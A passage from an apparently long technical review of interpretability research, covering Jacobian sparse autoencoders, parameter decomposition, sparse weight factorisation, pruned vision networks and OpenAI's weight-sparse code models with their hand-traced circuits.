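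However, each attribution graph explains only its own prompt, because another prompt activates other features and therefore uses other virtual weights. Researchers can summarise many prompts by giving more importance to virtual weights whose two features are often active together. This removes many connections from the summary, because in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, many virtual weights join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. These connections are still in the model, and a sufficiently unusual prompt could activate both features. An attribution graph for an ordinary prompt would not show the effect of these connections.

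### Jacobian SAEs

Since the number of connections depends on the choice of features, one response is to train the dictionaries to have few connections between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK SAEs together, one on the inputs of an MLP layer and the other on its outputs, without changing the language model. Their objective adds a penalty on connections to the usual reconstruction errors:

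input error + output error + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

J, the Jacobian, is a table whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly, taking into account everything the MLP does in between. With about 32,000 latents in each dictionary, the full table has around a billion entries per token. But if only k = 32 latents are active on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries are nonzero, and a short formula gives all of them at once. In one test, training the pair took 72 minutes, versus 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

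In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents scored about as well as ordinary ones on automated tests of interpretability. In one strongly connected pair, the input and output latents both fire just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't".

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so a slope near zero doesn't rule out a connection that appears when the input changes more. To test this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1, a large change given that their median activation is 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. In most of the other pairs, the output latent switched off abruptly once the input fell far enough.

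Farnik and colleagues also found much sparser Jacobians in trained language models than in models with random weights. This is encouraging because automated interpretability scores for SAEs had not distinguished trained models from random ones. But jacob_drori, commenting on the paper, pointed out that their measure counts slopes above a fixed threshold. If training only shrank the MLP's output, every slope would shrink too, and fewer would pass the threshold even though the pattern of connections was unchanged. The paper addresses this problem when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones. The sum of the absolute slopes was lower for Jacobian SAEs, while measures dominated by the largest slopes were about the same, so their connections were more concentrated. That check does not cover the comparison between trained and random models.

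An outside test found a modest benefit from Jacobian SAEs. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections between pairs of SAEs by importance, kept only the top n, and measured how far the language model's predictions moved from the originals. Their score combines the results for many values of n, and a lower score means that fewer connections are enough. In a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, Jacobian SAEs had a total score 8.5% lower than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They also did much worse in the first layer, but the scores there were so small that this hardly affected the total. The researchers could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which also contains attention.

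A different design, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the dictionaries of earlier layers. Its score for MLP layers was about 60% better than that of TopK SAEs after dividing by the number of possible connections, which is higher for Staircase SAEs because their dictionaries are larger. Without that adjustment, its score was better in the first layer and worse in the other three.

### The case against starting from activations

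Some critics attribute the excess connections to decomposing activations without considering how the rest of the model uses them.

Making activations sparser can make the connections between features denser. Suppose a model represents objects that come in ten colours and ten shapes, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape, describes every object with two active latents. A dictionary with 100 latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active latent per object, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But a later unit that detects blue then depends on ten latents instead of one. For 20 later units, one for each colour and each shape, the number of connections rises from 20 to 200.

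Activations can also contain patterns that the model does not use. If two of a model's inputs always lie on a complicated curve, an SAE may assign latents to different segments of the curve, even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated. Such latents could look meaningful because they describe something real about the data. A researcher has to examine what later layers do with the activations to distinguish these latents from features the model uses.

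Jacobian SAEs and transcoders partly take this into account by including the next computation in their objectives. A more radical response is to decompose the weights, which contain the whole computation.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD splits the weights of a trained network into components and trains those components to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, involving few layers and few independent directions.

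For example, the matrix with rows (2,0) and (0,2) is the sum of a component with rows (1,1) and (1,1) and another with rows (1,−1) and (−1,1). The second component outputs zero on the input (1,1), and the first outputs zero on (1,−1), so each of these inputs needs only one component. Neither component contains any zeros, although half the entries in the original matrix are zero. Parameter decomposition makes the use of the weights sparse on each input, which resembles activation sparsity more than weight sparsity.

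APD recovered the known parts of three kinds of toy network, but each of its components was as large as the entire network. The researcher also had to choose how many components should be active, and a wrong choice spoiled the result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needs less computation because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix needs only two lists of numbers, one that reads from the input and one that writes to the output. Both matrices in the example above are rank-one.

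For each input, a small network predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Another part of the objective pushes the importances towards zero. The random factors help prevent the method from treating two subcomponents as unnecessary just because they cancel each other. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output.

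Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the toy network that stores five features in two numbers and to a larger one that stores 40 in ten. It found one subcomponent per feature in both networks, each pointing in exactly the right direction and, on average, within about 1% of the right length. APD's components had been about 10% too short. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. But it split the output weights into 50 subcomponents that were active together, in effect a single block that every input uses.

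Olah and colleagues question the assumption that a network's weights are a sum of separate parts. In the smallest example of superposition, h = x₁ − x₂, a single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding together a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single component, but that becomes less natural when features overlap only partly and share only some of their weights.

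### Goodfire's decomposition of a language model

In May 2026, researchers at Goodfire applied a stronger version of the method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Besides shrinking supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, VPD searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

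The method split 24 weight matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that were active at least occasionally. An average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. The table compares the original model's loss with that of the decomposed model under different conditions. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
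|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents in use, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training, so these subcomponents capture much of its behaviour but miss most of what it learned later. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal damages the output. After 20 steps of search, the divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which is large enough to ruin the output. The Goodfire researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable.

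In an initial comparison, VPD achieved a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active units. That comparison favoured VPD, because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer separately. When both methods were trained on the same objective, VPD was no longer consistently better, though its results depended less on which objective was used. VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs, since the number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when the number available varied from half to four times the original.

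Parameter decomposition can greatly shrink some tables of connections. In one attention layer, the two matrices that determine which tokens attend to each other had 15 and 48 active subcomponents, leaving only 720 pairs to examine for each attention head. But Turner and colleagues note that subcomponents still affect one another through the residual stream. Multiplying out the paths between them gives virtual weights with the same kinds of interference.

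### Sparse factors for dense weights

Goodfire's subcomponents also have dense connections to the model's own units. In this model's MLP layers, a subcomponent of the input matrix generally reads from all 768 residual channels and writes to all 3,072 neurons. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, remove most of these connections. Their method replaces a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B, and minimises

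average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with L0(A) + L0(B) ≤ K

where h is a list of activations entering the matrix and K is the total number of nonzero weights allowed. The product passes through a row of intermediate units. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, so a researcher can trace or remove it separately. Nothing limits how many units are active. This puts exact zeros into the weights of a model after its training, without making its activations sparse.

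Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, using half as many nonzero weights as the original. The method needed a few thousand tokens of text to come close to the original model's predictions, whereas transcoders needed about a million. On four standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right pronoun, its circuits also needed far fewer connections. Counting connections favours sparse factors by design, since a single dense unit in place of this matrix has 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 connections. In a control experiment, however, two exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections to reproduce the same behaviour. Splitting the matrix into intermediate units was therefore not enough, which suggests that the sparsity itself is useful.

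They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 68% fewer than before. The small errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model that Yan and colleagues had trained with sparse weights from the start. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparsely trained model, but this excludes the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. Researchers who already have a trained model can ignore that earlier training, but for others the comparison is a poor guide to which approach needs less training overall.

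Even when 68% of the weights are zero, most pairs of units may still be connected. Suppose each unit writes to or reads from a random quarter of the 768 channels in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. An earlier unit's output and a later unit's input will then share about 48 channels, so the virtual weight between the two units will almost never be exactly zero. If each unit used only 20 channels, about 59% of pairs would share none and would have no direct connection.

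Sparse connections also do not guarantee that each unit has one meaning or works independently, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming so. They inspected six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that units feeding into an MLP's neurons often interact, because the neurons' nonlinearity acts on the units' combined output.

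### Why weights still need data

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that weights have no meaning apart from the data they act on. A researcher who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. On this view, activations are necessary because they connect the computation to things in the world.

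Parameter decomposition also relies on data in practice. Goodfire's method measures a subcomponent's importance on particular passages of text, and the researchers interpret it by reading the passages where it matters. One subcomponent, for example, responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether to decompose activations before looking for the connections than about whether to use activations at all.

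To measure what data contributes, Yan and colleagues also fitted sparse factors to the weights alone. With 75% fewer nonzero weights, this version came closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.37 instead of 0.42. But when the factors were very sparse, the version fitted to activations preserved the model's predictions better, because it put its limited number of weights into directions that the model often uses. For the same reason, a method that depends on data may fail to preserve a mechanism behind rare behaviour, or to mark it as important, if no text in the sample triggers it.

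## Pruned image networks: fewer weights, no more interpretable units

Engineers often delete weights from trained networks to save memory and computation. In magnitude pruning, they train a network, set its smallest weights to zero, retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and repeat. Large image classifiers can often lose 80% or 90% of their weights with little effect on accuracy. Pruning makes the weights sparse but doesn't limit how many units are active for a given image.

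*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested whether pruning makes a network easier to understand. It might, because the deleted weights were evidently unnecessary and may only have obscured a simpler computation. The paper also considered the opposite possibility, that a network with fewer weights has to squeeze its concepts together and becomes harder to interpret.

### How network dissection scores a unit

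Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). The method works on convolutional networks, where each unit applies the same small filter at every position in an image, producing a map of activations. It compares these maps with labels that mark where more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, appear in a collection of images.

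For each unit, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It marks the areas above this threshold and compares them with the area of each concept:

score = area in both / area in either

Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if its score for some concept exceeded 0.05. For example, suppose a unit marks 1,000 of the 200,000 pixels in a collection, dogs cover 3,000, and the two areas share 200. The score is the 200 shared pixels divided by the 3,800 in either area, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks do not show dogs. Still, a unit that marked 1,000 pixels at random would score only about 0.004.

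Bau and colleagues checked the method's labels with human raters, using units that people had already found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, partly because the collection had few labels for simple visual patterns. The method does not count a unit as interpretable if the unit detects something outside the collection.

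In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are special by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts the units detected fell by 80%. The score therefore depends on whether concepts line up with single units. Pruning could plausibly have improved it, because sparse weights set individual channels apart from other directions.

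### Interpretable units in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, then pruned it in rounds. In each round, they deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Eight rounds left 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) and sixteen left 2.8%. Resetting the weights let the network learn different concepts that suited its smaller size. The network kept all its units because the procedure deletes only connections.

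About half of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers were interpretable before pruning. The number of interpretable units stayed roughly constant until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually, with most of the loss coming after more than 90% of the weights had been removed. Accuracy followed almost the same course, and the number of distinct concepts followed a similar one. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts such as colours. The pattern was the same in three networks with different random starts.

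The total number of interpretable units stayed stable, but some units stopped being interpretable and others switched to a different concept. With 10.7% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. So a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept.

Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights that can be pruned without reducing a network's accuracy are also unnecessary for its interpretable units. Pruning did not reduce interpretability until accuracy fell, but it never clearly improved it. They tested only one type of network and one way of retraining, and they noted that deleting whole units might have a different effect.

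### A test of activations for a change in weights

Network dissection scores a unit using only its activations, so deleting 90% of a dog detector's incoming weights would not change its score if its activations stayed the same. But explaining how the unit detects dogs would then require tracing only a tenth as many connections.

The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that pruned networks have more interpretable units, but it also doesn't show that sparse weights are useless for interpretability. Their most obvious benefit would be simpler connections, which Frankle and Bau did not measure.

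### A score that untrained networks can pass

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, repeated the test with GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They deleted individual weights, whole filters or input channels, then scored the units' interpretability using a method from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

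This method, the Machine Interpretability Score, automates a test designed for people. In the test, a person sees some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then judges which of two new images activates it more. The automated version uses a measure of image similarity to choose. The score is its average probability of being right, so guessing gives 0.5. Across individual units, the score's correlation with human results is 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

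Von Rad and Seuffert found a correlation of only 0.092 between the share of weights deleted and the interpretability score. This correlation could hide a gain from light pruning followed by a loss from heavy pruning, but it shows no steady improvement as more weights are deleted.

They also doubted the measure because networks with 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly. A unit that responds only to blue is easy to predict even if the network is useless. In the final layer, where each unit represents one class, the scores were unexpectedly low and almost unrelated to how accurately the network recognised each class.

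Zimmermann and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during training. The units of an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. A high score can therefore mean that a unit does something simple, as with the SAE latents from randomised transformers.

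*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses and found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how interpretable it is.

### Saliency maps and combinations of patches

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Light pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, with most of the gain coming from the first 10% or 20% of deletions. This sparsity in the explanation is distinct from sparsity in the weights or activations.

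Heavier pruning made the network's concepts less distinct. For the parachute class, Suwal and colleagues grouped image patches that produced similar activations. In the original network, the main groups showed bright canopies against clear skies. After pruning removed 70% of the weights, most groups were mixed or irrelevant, and some contained text or abstract textures, yet accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.0%. In Frankle and Bau's experiment, by contrast, concepts and accuracy declined together. Suwal and colleagues judged their groups by eye and for only one class, so their result is weak evidence that pruning generally damages concepts. It does show that stable accuracy does not guarantee stable concepts, especially on an easy task.

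Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a saliency map fell on the labelled object. They found "sweet spots" where this score and accuracy both improved, at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50, but none in one of their two vision transformers. Pruning usually made the scores worse, and with many pruning levels and several measures, a few joint improvements could occur by chance. An accurate saliency map also gets a lower score when the network relies on the background.

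Pruning may also change how a network combines different parts of an image. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's output as a sum of effects from combinations of image patches. Some combinations have an effect only when all their patches are visible. Light pruning mainly removed combinations of four or more patches. About half of these raised the score for the correct class and half lowered it, so they largely cancelled out. Accuracy fell noticeably only when pruning began to remove combinations of one to three patches.

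This fits the idea that unnecessary weights obscure a simpler computation. But pruning can also create new combinations, so losing old ones does not prove that the whole function became simpler. Even if the relation between image and output did become simpler, it could still depend on thousands of connections inside the network.

### Drawing the connections of a small network

One small experiment examined the connections in a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers pruned the network from 26,432 weights to 539 and drew all the remaining operations as a graph. Accuracy fell from over 95% to 90.5%, and the graph was still hard to follow, with 963 nodes and 1,173 edges.

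Pruning only the later layers gave a clearer picture. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel, so its 784 weights can be shown as one image, which a person can take in at a glance. The new network kept 95% of its weights and reached 93.5% accuracy, and its later layers were small enough to trace value by value. In the graph, for example, the score for the digit 2 never changed, so the network chose 2 whenever all the other scores were lower.

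The network with far more weights was therefore easier to interpret. Pruning helped most when the researchers had no better way to display the weights.

The method worked poorly for convolutional networks. One had only 187 weights left and an accuracy of 80%, but its graph for a single digit still had 1,659 nodes. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so one surviving weight can produce many connections. The same is true of ResNet-50, so a person would have to follow more operations than it has weights.

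### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning simplifies circuits in DeiT-III, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang used magnitude pruning and a related method, Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it receives, so a small weight can survive if its input is usually strong.

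For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class, with every other node fixed at its average value. A circuit can be smaller because it imitates its model less accurately, so Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well. Zhang also limited the model's normalisation layers, which otherwise amplify the remaining nodes when others are removed and can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

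The table gives the results for Wanda followed by retraining. Modularity measures how cleanly the weights divide the units into groups with few connections between groups, compared with shuffled weights.

| | Original model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of all nodes in a circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
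| Share of remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Circuits had about three times fewer weights after 70% of the network's weights were pruned, and about nine times fewer after 90% were pruned. Deleting the same fractions at random would shrink any fixed set of connections by about 3.3 and 10 times, so the circuits lost no more weights than random deletion would remove. A typical circuit still had more than 11,000 nodes. A person would have fewer connections to trace into each node but no fewer nodes to understand. Circuits for different classes also overlapped at least as much as before, even though the weights had become more modular.

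The evidence that the circuits grew slightly is weaker than the evidence that they did not shrink. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their activations on other images instead of their average activations, the circuits in one version of the model with 90% of its weights pruned were no longer clearly larger than those in the original model.

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contained the weights each class depends on. After pruning 70% of the model's weights without retraining, Zhang restored only the deleted weights inside a class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For American alligators, pruning had cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%. Because the circuits did contain weights that mattered to their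 classes, their unchanged size is harder to dismiss as a flaw in the search.

Retraining can also distort comparisons between pruned and original models. In one test, individual neurons in the original model scored 0.853 for how well they distinguished classes, where chance is 0.5. The score fell to 0.773 after extra training without pruning, and was 0.791 for a model with 70% of its weights removed and the same extra training. If the pruned model had been compared only with the original, the loss caused by retraining would have looked like an effect of pruning.

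Zhang suggests that pruning leaves circuits large because it deletes weights after dense training has already organised the computation. Training with sparse weights might organise the computation differently, but Zhang did not train a vision transformer this way.

Pruning may also stop too early to make the connections readable. In ResNet-50's last layers, a 3-by-3 filter with 512 input channels has 4,608 incoming weights. If pruning removed weights evenly, about 490 would remain when Frankle and Bau's network began to lose accuracy. Gao and colleagues reached one weight in a thousand in a language model by limiting the number of nonzero weights during training. At that level, the filter would have about five.

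## A language model trained with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept most of their language models' weights at zero during training, so the models had to learn to compute with a small number of connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The team published the work in November 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

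All the models predict Python code, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. Their training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4 models. More than a quarter of it was deliberately simple and repetitive code, in the hope that small models would form recognisable circuits.

The limit on weights also applies to the token embeddings and biases. The exception is a dense table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. Without it, the model would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to store which tokens often follow each other. The models also have a mild limit on how many activations can be nonzero.

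### Zeroing weights at every step

In each training step, the AdamW optimiser first adjusts every weight, including those that are zero. The method then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

For example, suppose a matrix with four weights may keep two of them and contains (0.90, −0.05, 0, 0). If the optimiser changes it to (0.91, −0.04, 0.06, 0.01), the third weight is larger in magnitude than the second and replaces it, which gives (0.91, 0, 0.06, 0). A zero weight can return, but only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues believe their method doesn't explore the possible patterns of zeros as efficiently as it could.

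The models start out dense, and the limit on their number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, lowering the limit over the first 80% worked better. As the limit falls, the optimiser's step size is scaled up in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. When one weight in a thousand remains, this factor is about 32 times its starting value. Without the larger steps, starting from a dense model brought no benefit.

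The method is also designed to leave every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with too few is likely to die. Many neurons die anyway, which wastes part of the training.

### A mask for each task

To test whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it chooses whether to open a file for reading or for writing, based on the file's name. In another, it distinguishes a "for" loop from a "while" loop. For each task, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could still choose correctly.

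The search gives each node a switch, controlled by a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search fixes the node at its average activation over the training code. Training the switches minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. Because a switch flips suddenly, the slope of the objective is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. The method therefore calculates slopes as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. Afterwards, it adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The results depend heavily on the search settings, so Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for every combination of model and task.

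The same switches apply to every prompt and every position in the text. Each circuit therefore has to work for the whole task, unlike an attribution graph, which explains one prompt.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues drew all of them in one diagram. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) divides its operation into four steps:

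1. The token embeddings record single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One neuron is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the type to the last token.
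4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The third step uses an attention head, which gives each earlier token a key and a value, and gives the last token a query. Multiplying the query by each key produces a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores to fractions, and the head outputs the average of the values weighted by those fractions. Suppose the query is 1, the opening quote's key is 5, and the keys of nine other tokens are 0. The quote then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94.

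In the real circuit, the query is almost the same for every token. Replacing it with a constant throughout the training code raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The head therefore needs only one channel for queries and keys and one for values.

Together, the two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. In a dense model with a residual stream of the same width, a single neuron would have 4,096. A person could examine all 41 edges without knowing the task, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit from its weights, without task-specific data. But they used the task to find it. They also checked the nodes on the rest of the code the model was trained on, where some had exactly one meaning and others did not.

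### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit starts by marking each opening bracket. An attention head with nearly constant scores then weights every token about equally, so it outputs the average of these marks over the text so far. The circuit uses this average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares the average with a threshold and promotes the double closing bracket if the average is above it.

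This explanation predicts two mistakes. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit can distinguish them. But if the nested list continues to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit will close it with a single bracket. A flat list that follows a comment with an unmatched opening bracket could average 0.2, and the circuit will close it with two.

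The unpruned model made both mistakes. Its errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the channel that represents depth. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the whole model would behave on prompts outside the original task.

However, the wiring is much harder to read without the task. The table compares the main components of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand. The third circuit determines whether a variable contains a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

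| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket counter without task data, and they think the variable tracker might also be difficult to trace this way. Their account of the bracket counter leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. They simplified it further by removing a second attention layer that also wrote to the depth channel and strengthening the first to compensate. Removing the second layer's contribution from the full model raised the loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled copy of the first layer's raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the second layer was mostly redundant. But they warn that such adjustments can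 hide superposition.

These three tasks are also favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose them for circuits that looked simple. The team spent about one working day on each task.

### Smaller circuits at equal loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted the training code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When the researchers removed these small circuits and kept the rest of the model, it performed much worse on the tasks, so the circuits contained nodes that the full model needed.

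The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. In a dense model, 20 neurons that read from 20 channels have 400 edges, but most of those edges don't exist in a model where only one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Zhang's pruned vision transformers also had circuits with far fewer edges, but as many nodes as before pruning. The individual residual channels of a dense model are also largely arbitrary, so the same model might have smaller circuits in other units. Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits when they switched from MLP outputs to neurons.

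Making the models wider improved their predictions and shrank their circuits, as long as the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. Doubling the width quadruples the size of each matrix, which allows more possible connections. It also doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many nonzero weights. When Gao and colleagues allowed more nonzero weights in a model of fixed width, its predictions improved but its circuits grew. Training on more code generally had the same two effects. The researchers could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

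A small circuit can still have complicated activations. The depth channel in the bracket counter has three meaningful levels (outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list), so knowing whether it is active is not enough to interpret it. Gao and colleagues tested how common this was by restricting every node in a circuit to two possible values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights made circuits larger but easier to simplify in this way.

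### Circuits that the full model does not use

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiment with models trained on short English stories. Two tasks required the model to choose a pronoun that matched a name, and a third required it to choose between a question mark and a full stop. The replication measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. On the pronoun tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

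The researcher then tested whether the pruned circuits worked in the same way as the full model. In one test, the correct next word was "is" if the sentence contained a man's name and "when" if it contained a woman's. Ordinary text doesn't follow this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was only a little harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes.

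Pruning can create such behaviour by removing a node that normally cancels out another. Suppose that after a man's name, one node raises the score for "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. The full model shows no preference for "is", but if a search keeps only the first node, the pruned model will prefer it. A search over thousands of nodes can find many useful combinations of this kind. Earlier work on images showed that a similar search can find circuits that perform well in networks with random weights.

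Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit. It still worked because the search had kept only value channels that were strong on names and weak elsewhere. Another node was negative for women's names in the circuit but positive for men's names in the full model.

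The most serious failure appeared on prompts that the search had not used. After a prompt such as "When Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. A circuit could get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work on the sentences used in the search, which all had one man and one woman, but the second rule wrongly gives "her" when both names are male.

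On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on the new sentences. Others gave it a much higher probability, although all the runs used the same model and settings.

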